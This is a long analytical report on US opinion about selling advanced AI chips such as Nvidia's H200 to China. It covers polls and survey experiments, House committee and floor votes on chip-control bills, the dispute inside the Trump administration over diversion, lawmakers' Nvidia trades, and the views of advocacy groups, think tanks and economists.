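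The later polls can't settle the matter either. The pollsters didn't tell respondents that Trump had approved sales of the H200, and many Republicans may not have known. Others may have assumed that any chip Trump allowed to be sold could not be very sensitive, and so seen no conflict between supporting his decision and supporting a ban on "sensitive high-tech products."

Republicans who followed the news heard conflicting messages from their own party. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). The Republican head of a congressional committee on China criticised the deal, according to Semafor's *Trump’s Nvidia deal draws backlash from lawmakers* (2025).

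Democrats heard a clearer message in December, when their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of "selling out America" by allowing the H200 sales (Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America'*). Support for prohibition among Democrats was five points higher in the next Chicago Council survey, but that increase could also be due to chance.

There is no sign that Trump's decisions reduced Republican support for restrictions in principle. It is unclear whether Republicans would defend the H200 sales if they knew the decision was Trump's. A pollster could test this by describing the sales to all respondents and telling a random half that Trump made the decision.

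### What survey experiments add

Political scientists use experiments to study how cues, threats and costs affect survey answers. Experiments on trade, tariffs and foreign apps give some idea of how answers about AI chip controls might change, though none tested chips.

*Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) measured how people react to a message when they disagree with its source on another issue. Respondents read an argument for the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, either alone or together with a position on abortion. Support for the trade agreement was 18 points lower among those who disagreed with the abortion position than among those who read the trade argument alone. That comparison involved 374 people and had a standard error of about five points, so the effect was probably between 8 and 28 points. Agreeing with the abortion position made no detectable difference.

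In that experiment, disagreement pushed people away more strongly than agreement drew them in. If opinion on chips works the same way, attributing the H200 sales to Trump would lower support among Democrats more than it would raise it among Republicans. This is only a guess, since abortion is an unusually divisive issue and most people have much firmer views about Trump than about an unnamed author.

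*Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists* (Bulman, 2022) suggests that fear of China need not lead people to favour restrictions. It combined a nationally representative survey of 1,016 Americans with an experiment on 1,015 people recruited online. In the surveys, people who feared conflict with China had become less supportive of Trump's tariffs since 2018, apparently because they thought trade made war less likely. In the experiment, reading an argument that trade promotes peace lowered support for the trade war overall, but had no effect on people who already worried about security. However, tariffs cover ordinary goods, and someone who thinks trade in those goods keeps the peace could still object to selling China chips with military uses.

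Concern about which country gains more may be closer to the argument over chips. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments in the US and China and found evidence that worry about unequal gains makes people more critical of economic cooperation, particularly in the declining power. American Compass appeals to the same concern when it argues for keeping "the biggest possible lead." Voters who compare the two countries' positions in this way could see a sale as a loss even if it benefits both.

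People may also care about the details of a particular product. *U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* examined which foreign apps Americans would ban. Respondents were less inclined to ban apps that were privately owned or protected users' data well, and different groups of Americans gave very similar answers. The chip polls have mostly asked about broad categories. A similar study could vary the chip's performance, the buyer, the safeguards and the money at stake to find out which of these change people's answers.

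### How much voters care

Many people have no firm opinion on technology restrictions. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports an April survey of 1,000 adults in which people could say that they neither approved nor disapproved of restricting China's access to critical technologies such as AI. That was the most common answer, at 44 percent.

| Question | More restrictive | Less restrictive | Neither or not sure |
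|---|---|---|---|
| American Compass: selling AI chips to China | 58% (no sales) | 42% (older or best chips) | Not offered |
| YouGov, 2026: sharing AI research with Chinese companies | 53% | 10% | 36% |
| Verasight: restricting China's access to critical technologies | 40% | 17% | 44% |
| YouGov, 2025: ending limits on AI chip sales worldwide | 37% | 30% | 34% |

The restrictive side leads on all four questions but has a majority on only two, so wording affects whether a poll shows that most Americans support limits. Support for the less restrictive side varies even more, from 10 percent on sharing AI research to 42 percent in the American Compass survey, which offered the compromise on older chips and had no "not sure" option.

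Many Americans can support a restriction without much confidence in its results. Verasight's *Two-thirds of Americans say U.S. tech sanctions are ineffective or counterproductive* (2025) covers another question from the same survey, in which 35 percent thought the sanctions were effective in stopping the targeted firms from developing technology, 35 percent thought they were not effective and 29 percent thought they were counterproductive. The headline may make opinion look more negative than it is, because three of the five possible answers were unfavourable and "not effective" was in the middle, where undecided people often end up.

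Attention to the subject is also limited. Forty-two percent of adults were following news about US-China relations at least somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent for the economy and 65 percent for immigration (Montanaro, 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*). Chip exports are a small part of US-China relations, so probably fewer people were following them.

None of these results shows that a candidate's position on chip exports would change anyone's vote. A member of Congress who supports tighter limits can expect most voters who hear about it to approve, but one who quietly opposes them probably faces little electoral risk unless an opponent makes it an issue. The surveys on attention were conducted before the Nvidia scandal of November 2026. More people may have heard about chip exports since then, though they may have heard more about Jensen Huang than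 about export licences.

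## How members of Congress have voted

Members of Congress from both parties have voted for tighter chip controls by large margins. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls in the House, has approved the Remote Access, AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills with no more than eight votes against any of them. The full House passed the Remote Access bill by 369 to 22. None of these votes required members to say whether China should get the H200. When Democrats on the committee forced a vote on roughly that question in January 2026, the parties took opposite sides.

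### The counts

The "party gap" in the table is the difference between the percentage of Republicans and the percentage of Democrats who voted yes. Members who voted "present" count as voting, but not as voting yes.

| Vote in 2026 | Result | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, House, 12 January | 369–22 | 167–22 | 202–0 | 12 points |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, committee, 21 January | 42–2, one present | Two no, one present, the rest yes | All yes | 11 to 13 points |
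| Amendment on the dangers of H200 sales, committee, 21 January | Rejected | All no | All yes | 100 points |
| Chip Security Act, committee, 26 March | 42–0 | All yes | All yes | 0 |
| MATCH Act, committee, 22 April | 36–8 | – | – | Unknown |
| For comparison: Roy amendment to a spending bill, House, 14 January | 163–257, one present | 163–46, one present | 0–211 | 78 points |

The party counts for the House floor come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* and *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 14, 2026*. The MATCH count is in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), and the Chip Security count is in *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office.

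Every Democrat who voted on AI OVERWATCH supported it, as did roughly 88 percent of Republicans, a gap of about 12 points between the parties. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* names the three members who did not vote yes, all of them Republicans. The article does not give the number of Republicans among the 45 voting members, so the 88 percent assumes there were 25, of whom 22 voted yes. With 23 Republicans the share would be 87 percent, and with 28 it would be 89 percent.

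The same calculation gives a very different result for the amendment by Chip Roy, a Texas Republican. Of 210 Republicans, 163 (78 percent) voted yes. No Democrats did, so the gap between the parties was 78 points, even though 46 Republicans broke with their party.

Democrats were more supportive than Republicans on both bills where the parties differed by about 12 points. Among the voters whom the AI Policy Institute polled on AI OVERWATCH, Republicans were more supportive, possibly because Republicans in Congress know that the bill would constrain a Republican president and many voters do not. But the gap in the committee comes from only three members, which is too few to support much of an explanation.

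The MATCH Act was more contentious, with eight votes against, more than all but two of the 22 measures the committee approved that day. The committee's summary doesn't give the eight members' names or parties. Two other votes in the session split 25 to 19, which suggests that 25 Republicans and 19 Democrats were voting. If so, the party gap on MATCH could range from almost nothing, if the eight came from both parties in proportion, to 42 points, if all were Democrats.

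### Who voted no, and why

Darrell Issa of California, who voted "present" on AI OVERWATCH, was the only one of the three holdouts to explain his vote at the meeting. He objected that the bill would start to turn Congress into a regulator, and said that "Congress is not a good regulator". He also worried that congressional review would hold up chip production, and suggested moving the review to the start of the licensing process. He wanted the sponsors to revise the bill in consultation with the administration. His objections were to the review process, and he didn't argue that China should get more chips.

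Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no without speaking. They probably don't object to export controls in general, since both, along with Issa, had voted for the Remote Access bill nine days earlier (Congressional Record, 2026). In April, McCormick was also an original cosponsor of the MATCH Act (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). His record is consistent with David Sacks's argument for selling chips while withholding the machines that make them, but he may have had some other reason for his votes.

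The votes of the 22 Republicans who opposed the Remote Access bill are harder to interpret. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that none of them spoke in the debate. Twenty of them also voted against the next bill that evening, which extended duty-free treatment for imports from Africa, so many may have had reasons that had little to do with chips, such as objections to how the House was handling legislation or to federal power in general. Three of the 22, Keith Self of Texas, Sheri Biggs of South Carolina and Eli Crane of Arizona, have cosponsored AI OVERWATCH, which would restrict chip sales much more directly.

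### Who sponsors the bills

Sponsorship is in one way better evidence of a member's views than a vote, because it is voluntary. When a bill comes up for a vote, members have to take a position or be seen to avoid one.

| Bill | Leading Republicans | Leading Democrats | Supporters by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast, Sen. Jim Banks | Sen. Elizabeth Warren, Rep. Gregory Meeks | 33 Republicans, 4 Democrats (House amendment) |
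| Chip Security Act | Rep. Bill Huizenga | Rep. Bill Foster | 17 Republicans, 13 Democrats |
| MATCH Act | Rep. Michael Baumgartner, Sen. Pete Ricketts | Sen. Andy Kim | 19 Republicans, 9 Democrats (House cosponsors) |

*Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, names the act's two House leaders. Legis1, a legislative tracking site, counts the act's supporters. The MATCH figures come from the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH figures count the sponsors that the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists for the version Mast tried to attach to the defence bill in June. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, led the Remote Access bill.

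All three sponsor lists have more Republicans than Democrats, and AI OVERWATCH's is especially lopsided. When the committee voted in January, all 15 of Mast's cosponsors were Republicans. They included the chairmen of the House intelligence committee and the House select committee on China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). They signed a bill that a White House adviser was publicly attacking.

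Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted stricter rules than Mast's AI OVERWATCH bill set, so the short list of Democrats does not mean that the party wanted looser ones. In December 2025 he had introduced his own bill to prohibit sales of advanced chips, including the H200, to China and other countries of concern, but it had not received a committee vote by the time Mast's bill did. Meeks said he wished Mast's bill banned the H200 too, but he supported it because it would delay those sales, allow Congress to review them and stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, another leading Democrat on the committee, also came to support the bill after Mast added the two-year ban, according to her office's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026).

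### How much a committee vote costs

Members usually take little political risk by voting yes in committee. The bill still has to pass both chambers and avoid or survive a veto, so a member can please supporters of tight controls without being responsible for a lost sale. A member with doubts can also vote yes and hope the bill changes later.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 22 measures on 22 April, ten of them with no votes against. One of the ten, by Meeks, was meant to speed up the processing of export licences. The committee also voted 37 to 7 for a bill to promote exports of American AI systems and hardware around the world. Unanimous votes on export control bills are therefore fairly normal, and they don't always mean support for stricter controls.

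AI OVERWATCH is a partial exception, because committee Republicans who voted yes were defying Sacks, who had publicly opposed the bill. Mast tried to reduce the political risk by presenting the bill as a continuation of Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips, so that Republicans could vote for it and still claim to support Trump's policy. He said that his final text drew on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration, and the committee said in a press release that the bill "codifies important national security requirements" from the administration's H200 rule.

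Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, offered an amendment that would have removed this ambiguity by adding a statement that H200 chips are important and that selling them to China endangers national security. The vote split entirely along party lines, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Mast objected that the amendment would "disregard" the security conditions his bill placed on sales.

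The vote on Amo's amendment shows that committee Republicans could support review and still be unwilling to condemn the president's decision on the record. It doesn't show that they wanted to sell the H200. The statement would have had no legal effect, and Republicans may simply have refused to help Democrats criticise Trump. Mast had written publicly that he advised against the sales.

That distinction could matter if Congress tried to stop a particular licence under AI OVERWATCH. Overriding a veto by Trump would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024. Even if all of them voted to override, at least 75 Republicans would have to join them in directly opposing Trump, and the recorded votes are little evidence of how many would.

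### Which bills reach the floor

The Speaker and the majority leader largely decide what the House votes on. They brought up the Remote Access bill under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Leaders mostly use it for bills they expect to pass easily, and the committee had already approved this one 51 to 0. The 369 votes are good evidence of support for this bill but weak evidence of how the House would vote on a more divisive one, which leaders would be less likely to bring up this way.

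Because the Remote Access bill leaves the decision on controls to the administration, members could also support it for opposite reasons. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, praised the "authority and flexibility" it would give all administrations. Amo said that by passing it, members would tell Trump to do more to protect American technology, and he attacked Trump for repealing Biden's AI diffusion rule and loosening controls on chips for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both voted yes, as did Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who thinks the US should sell China chips less powerful than its best.

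Leaders can also bring a bill to the floor under a "closed rule", which lets the House debate it but not amend it. The *Committee on Rules Democratic Staff Report, Part I* (2025) counts 168 closed rules under Speaker Mike Johnson, more than 70 percent of all the rules his majority had issued. The report is a partisan complaint, and majorities of both parties have used closed rules. Closed rules still affect the voting record, because a member who wanted to ban H200 sales outright might never get the chance to vote for a ban.

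Committee chairs have similar power in the Senate. Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He first signaled support for the chip bills in December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By then House committee members had been on the record for at least seven months.

### The Senate's 2025 defence bill

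Supporters of chip controls have often tried to attach them to the annual defence bill, because it is large and Congress almost always passes it. Since the bill covers so many other subjects, a member's vote on it is a poor measure of their opinion on chip controls.

In September 2025, supporters of the GAIN AI Act were urging Senate leaders to let it advance as part of the defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). The Senate passed the defence bill in October by 77 to 20, and Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* reported that the act was included.

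Seventy-seven senators voted for the bill that included the GAIN AI Act, but their votes don't show how many supported the chip measure itself. The bill authorised a year of military spending and contained many other provisions, which could have decided a senator's vote either way. The measure's inclusion does show that the senators managing the bill were willing to carry it, and that its opponents couldn't or didn't keep it out at that stage. The House's version had no similar provision, according to Mondaq, and Congress later dropped the measure from the final bill.

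### The 2027 defence bills

In 2026 the Senate's defence text again included the chip provisions. On 14 July Banks announced in his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the text included AI OVERWATCH. Like Mast, he described it as putting Trump's own restrictions into law. *Tech* (2026), a news report his office posted the next day, said that the manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of the bill, would also include the Chip Security and MATCH acts and shorten AI OVERWATCH's ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months.

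The report reasonably presented this as a sign of broad support among senior senators, but gave no count. Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Their vote does not show opposition to the chip measure, which Warren, a fellow Democrat, was leading. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own bill.

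House supporters also tried to add the measures to the defence bill. In June, Mast filed AI OVERWATCH as an amendment to the House version. Huizenga filed the chip security text and Baumgartner filed MATCH, each in an amendment titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Rules Committee chooses which amendments the House will consider, so filing one does not guarantee a vote. The House apparently passed its bill without the three measures. In late August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) described them as part of the Senate's version and reported that three conservative groups were asking House leaders to make sure the final bill included them.

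The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 to 212, a vote that *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) calls largely party-line. The vote would be very weak evidence of members' views on chip controls even if the bill had included the three measures. Almost all Democrats voted no, but all 202 Democrats who voted on the Remote Access bill in January had supported it, and they are unlikely to have turned against chip controls in six months.

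The rest of the bill gave members many other possible reasons for their votes. It authorised a record $1.15 trillion in military spending. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee debated more than 900 amendments over 14 hours, on subjects from the Iran war to the official name of the Defense Department and the musician Kid Rock. The committee approved the bill by 44 to 12, with only Democrats voting against it. Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, said in the conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that she voted yes because the bill "rebuilds America's Arsenal of Freedom".

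### Lawmakers who trade Nvidia shares

More than two dozen members of Congress reported that they or their families traded Nvidia shares in 2025, according to NOTUS's *Nvidia Won Trump’s Favor. These Federal Lawmakers Stand to Profit*. Cleo Fields, a Louisiana Democrat, reported buying at least $4 million worth over the year. Several others said a spouse or outside adviser had made the trades without their involvement.

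There is no sign that the 20 House members whom NOTUS names as traders voted differently from their colleagues on the Remote Access bill. In the January roll call, 17 of them voted yes, one voted no and two did not vote. Support among those who voted was 94 percent, the same as in the House as a whole. The one no vote came from Self, who cosponsors AI OVERWATCH. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican whose family sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares in June 2025, also cosponsors AI OVERWATCH. None of the three Republicans who withheld support from that bill in committee is among the traders NOTUS names.

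This comparison can't rule out an effect, because it covers only 18 votes on a popular bill and trading reports don't show how many shares a member still owned when the House voted. Members can also help a company in ways that leave no record, such as asking a committee chair to delay a bill. Motives are hard to isolate too, as in Khanna's case. His wife's family trust bought Nvidia shares, Nvidia is in his district, and he openly supports selling China some chips, but he voted for the Remote Access bill, as did every other Democrat who voted.

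## Where officials, economists and advocacy groups stand

Outside Congress, supporters of tighter chip controls include populist conservatives, progressive groups, AI safety advocates and former officials of both parties, often for different reasons. Opponents include free-market conservatives, several think tanks and, at times, the officials who run the controls. The Trump administration is divided over how hard to pursue companies that help China get chips stronger than the H200, and less so over selling China the H200 itself. Academic economists are mostly unsure whether the controls will keep the US ahead.

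### The split inside the administration

In early 2025 the administration could have either tightened or loosened export controls. After the H200 decision, the historian Miller (2025) recalled in *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* that the administration's staff had included many long-standing China hawks who hoped to tighten trade policy.

By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration's senior economic officials were defending chip sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the US should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", while keeping the best chips at home. In August, Fortune (2025) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that he did not want Chinese technology to become the standard in emerging markets. Both arguments resemble the one David Sacks made. A speaker at a Council on Foreign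 Relations briefing said that officials now tended to assume that whatever is good for American companies is good for national security, which had generally not been the view before.

In 2026 Bessent and Lutnick disagreed over whether to act against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who oversees BIS, resisted. At the November meeting Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted to go ahead, while Lutnick warned of a trade war. The dispute was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies sending restricted chips to blacklisted Chinese buyers.

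This account relies on six unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to make Lutnick look bad, and the Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted him. But Bessent also gave public evidence of the disagreement when he said on television that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months but "Commerce has the pen" (Croucher, 2026, *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*).

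In mid-November the Commerce Department published a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, the practice the Remote Access Security Act addresses. According to the rule's text, Commerce issued it at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, said this unusual wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, 18 days after Trump's third approval.

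Bessent and Lutnick are much closer on older chips. On 20 November Bessent said no further limits on them were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Croucher describes Bessent's camp as wanting to cut off China's access to advanced American technology, but Bessent evidently accepts the H200 policy, much as he accepted H20 sales in 2025. He is now more willing to fight publicly over enforcement. Rubio, Hegseth and Greer backed him on diversion, but that does not show what they think about licensed H200 sales.

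Commerce officials have defended those sales partly by pointing out how few took place. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That doesn't show that his department was strict, because by 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested. That total was close to the nearly 900,000 that Khawam estimated the January rule would allow. It included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

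Shipments were low at least partly because the Chinese government restricted purchases, as Nvidia told its investors. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. BIS says its approach follows the January rule.

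Trump has not settled the dispute. Hours after the remote-access rule came out, he told reporters that he understood "both sides" and that acting could cause "a blow-up with China". He said the choice was between not insulting China and doing "what you have to do", and that neither view was wrong or right. His stated worry was diplomatic, whereas Lutnick's 2025 argument for sales was that they would make China dependent. If relations with China worsened, Trump could favour tighter controls without changing his mind about the value of selling chips.

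### Conservatives for and against the limits

Republican security hawks treat advanced chips much like weapons. Representative Brian Mast argued that Congress should know what chip sellers want to sell, comparing them to "AI arms dealers", according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act. He called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the iceberg" and says he warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access.

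The scandal has made more Republicans willing to criticise the administration. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota predicted that Elizabeth Warren and several Republicans on the Banking Committee would keep up the pressure even if Trump lobbied against new legislation. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) raises the possibility of a veto-proof majority. Promises made during a scandal are weak evidence of such a majority, since no Republican has yet had to vote to override Trump on chips.

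American Compass, the think tank behind the May 2026 survey, represents populist conservatives who distrust trade with China in general. Its policy framework, *Stop Selling the Rope*, calls for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, and in another report the group argues for ending China's normal trade status. American Compass argues that China welcomes American companies, takes their technology and then pushes them out, citing solar panels and electric vehicles as examples. On this view, Nvidia would eventually lose the Chinese market anyway, so selling there now only helps its future competitors.

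In American Compass's own survey, only 18 percent of those who wanted a full ban, as the group does, chose this argument as the best reason for one. More than twice as many chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime.

Not all of Trump's populist supporters want tighter rules. The activist Laura Loomer joined Sacks in opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act, which many in the MAGA movement saw as an attack on the president's authority. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican who supported the bill, accused influencers of spreading lies about it on behalf of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists. His accusation suggests that some Republicans did not think the online campaign reflected their voters' views.

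Free-market conservatives object to the controls themselves. The economist Moore (2026) argues in *Government control of chip sales has a shocking downside* that the controls put politicians and bureaucrats in charge of a global market and reduce American companies' sales. Unlike Loomer's objection, Moore's would still apply if Trump endorsed the bill.

### Democrats and progressive groups

Leading Democrats also say that chip sales threaten national security, but they focus more on who makes the decisions. At a news conference during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Warren said Congress should set export policy through legislation. She objected to letting "tech billionaires" such as Jensen Huang negotiate it away, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to bargain away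 export controls to China.

Huang's later testimony partly supports Warren's description of how the policy came about. Cameron (2026) reports in *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony* that Huang told lawmakers Trump had first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds from chip sales, and that he had suggested 15 percent and accepted 25. This negotiation is close to what Warren was complaining about, though it doesn't show that the sales were harmful.

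The White House replied to Schumer that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technology go abroad. Nvidia did sell the H20 to China under Biden, but export rules at the time blocked sales of the much more powerful H200.

Progressives who worry about corporate power have joined in since the scandal. The advocacy group Public Citizen published a timeline titled *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Congressional Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia received preferential treatment during the Megaspeed investigation (Mollman, 2026, *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny*). Someone mainly concerned about favouritism might accept chip sales under rules that Congress wrote and officials applied equally to every company, and so would side with American Compass on AI OVERWATCH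 but not on a full ban.

### AI safety groups, former officials and think tanks

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for safeguards on AI, lobbied Republicans before the committee vote on AI OVERWATCH. In a fact sheet, it said that China had admitted it could not beat the US in AI without better chips, and that the bill would speed up exports to allies in line with Trump's AI plan.

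Those arguments were well chosen for Republicans, but they are about winning a competition, not safety. AI safety advocates often care about chips for another reason. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so governments can count and track them far more easily than software. Controls could therefore help governments oversee dangerous AI development in any country. This reason supports location checks at least as strongly as a ban on sales to China.

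Former officials of both parties have argued for tight limits. McGuire, who served under Biden, wants a full ban. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for stronger controls in the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2025. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told *Newsweek* he saw no sign that officials had considered national security when they let China have the chips. He also said that Commerce should have blacklisted Megaspeed as soon as its investigation began.

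Opponents quote Gina Raimondo, who oversaw the controls as Biden's commerce secretary and called trying to hold China back a "fool's errand". The analyst Paul Triolo cited the remark in an Open to Debate event, where he argued that the controls had no clearly stated goal and that most experts put Chinese developers only three months behind. But Raimondo was arguing that investment at home mattered more than controls, and she had tightened the controls herself while in office.

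Think tanks are divided as well. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing argued against the H200 sales, saying the chip was six times better than the best one then available to China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) wants the government to keep semiconductor controls "to a minimum", because lost sales leave American companies with less money for research.

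ITIF (2025) estimated that if all American semiconductor sales to China ended, US firms could lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research spending by about 24 percent. Most of those chips have nothing to do with AI, so the figures greatly overstate the cost of blocking the H200. In the same model, Chinese companies gain only $9 billion of the lost sales, while companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan gain $62 billion. This is a reason to coordinate export controls with allies as well as a reason to avoid the controls.

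The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published opposing essays on whether controls protect or erode the American lead. The finance professor Macchiavelli wrote the sceptical essay in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), traces the disagreement to differing predictions and timelines. That seems right for much of the think-tank debate. If advanced AI will matter most in the next few years, a short delay for China matters a lot, but over a longer period China has more time to build replacements.

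### What economists expect

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls a fixed panel of prominent American economists. It asked them about semiconductor controls around September 2025, judging by references to the government's recent stake in Intel and to new Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips. Of the 45 panelists, 41 responded and rated their confidence in their answers. The percentages in the Clark Center's *Chip War* give more weight to confident answers.

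- Will US controls on advanced chip technology and equipment contribute substantially to American dominance of the industry over ten years? Fifty-seven percent were uncertain. More of the rest disagreed than agreed, so agreement was at most about 21 percent.
- Will the controls substantially raise China's presence in the industry over ten years? Sixty-three percent agreed, including 5 percent who strongly agreed. Thirty-three percent were uncertain and 4 percent disagreed.
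- Will historians judge in ten years that current US sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs in critical sectors substantially improved the median American's welfare? Eighty percent disagreed, including 14 percent who strongly disagreed.

Many of the economists' comments were about China's response. Darrell Duffie of Stanford wrote that controls increase China's incentive to develop and produce chips. Ivan Werning of MIT thought the controls would probably help the US in the short term, but was much less certain that they would over ten years, because of Chinese investment. Others doubted that the US would carry out the policy well. William Nordhaus of Yale expected the technology to leak within a few years, Anil Kashyap of Chicago called the policies "erratic", and Kenneth Judd of Stanford doubted that the controls would be based on the national interest.

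Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale was one of the few who agreed with the first statement. She wrote that she had been sceptical until her own research convinced her that earlier controls had slowed China down. She added that China might still come to dominate the industry, but despite the controls and not because of them.

None of the questions asked whether the US should have export controls, though the results can easily be misread as a vote against them. The first two questions covered equipment as well as chips, and David Autor of MIT considered chip design software and ASML's machines more important than chip sales. The third also covered tariffs, which raise prices for consumers, so it is a poor guide to opinion on chip controls alone. Goldberg wrote that slowing China down has little to do with the median citizen's welfare. An economist could think that controls will do nothing for household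 incomes and still support them for military reasons.

No comparable panel of security specialists or AI researchers appears to have answered questions about chip controls. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* is a structured survey, but of American exporters, who reported that BIS reviews were taking longer on average and that it was harder to learn an application's status. A company can complain about slow licensing and still support the controls, so the survey doesn't measure support for them.

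### Why economists are less sure than security officials

Economists and security officials are mostly judging different outcomes. According to Brookings (2024), officials originally worried that Chinese companies' growing technological capabilities would be used for intelligence gathering or military power. If the aim is to prevent that, keeping a particular chip from a particular buyer for two years can count as a success. The Clark Center asked economists about an entire industry over a decade, which gives Chinese companies much more time to find substitutes and smugglers much more time to find routes.

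The outcomes are also harder to observe, because economists can't know how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the controls. Autor doubted that anyone could be certain about the welfare question, even afterwards. Duffie thought the effect on prosperity was probably negative and the effect on security presumably positive, and so was unsure about the net effect. Officials responsible only for security have less need to weigh the two.

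Their jobs probably add to the difference. An economist can safely answer "uncertain", but a licensing official has to approve or refuse. Officials may also have seen classified intelligence on military buyers, which could justify more confidence. But they risk more blame for a chip that turns up in a weapon than for a lost sale, which could make them too cautious. Without a survey, no one can say how confident officials are as a group. Those who speak in public may be unusually confident. The dispute between Bessent and Lutnick shows that officials with access to the same intelligence can disagree about what to do.

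### What open letters can show

Much of the other evidence about elite opinion comes from letters and public statements. In September 2026 industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to congressional leaders to oppose adding Cotton's chip security bill to the defence bill. They argued that even the impression of more government control over American technology would make foreign customers distrust it. The three conservative groups that had written to House leaders in August wanted Cotton's bill added.

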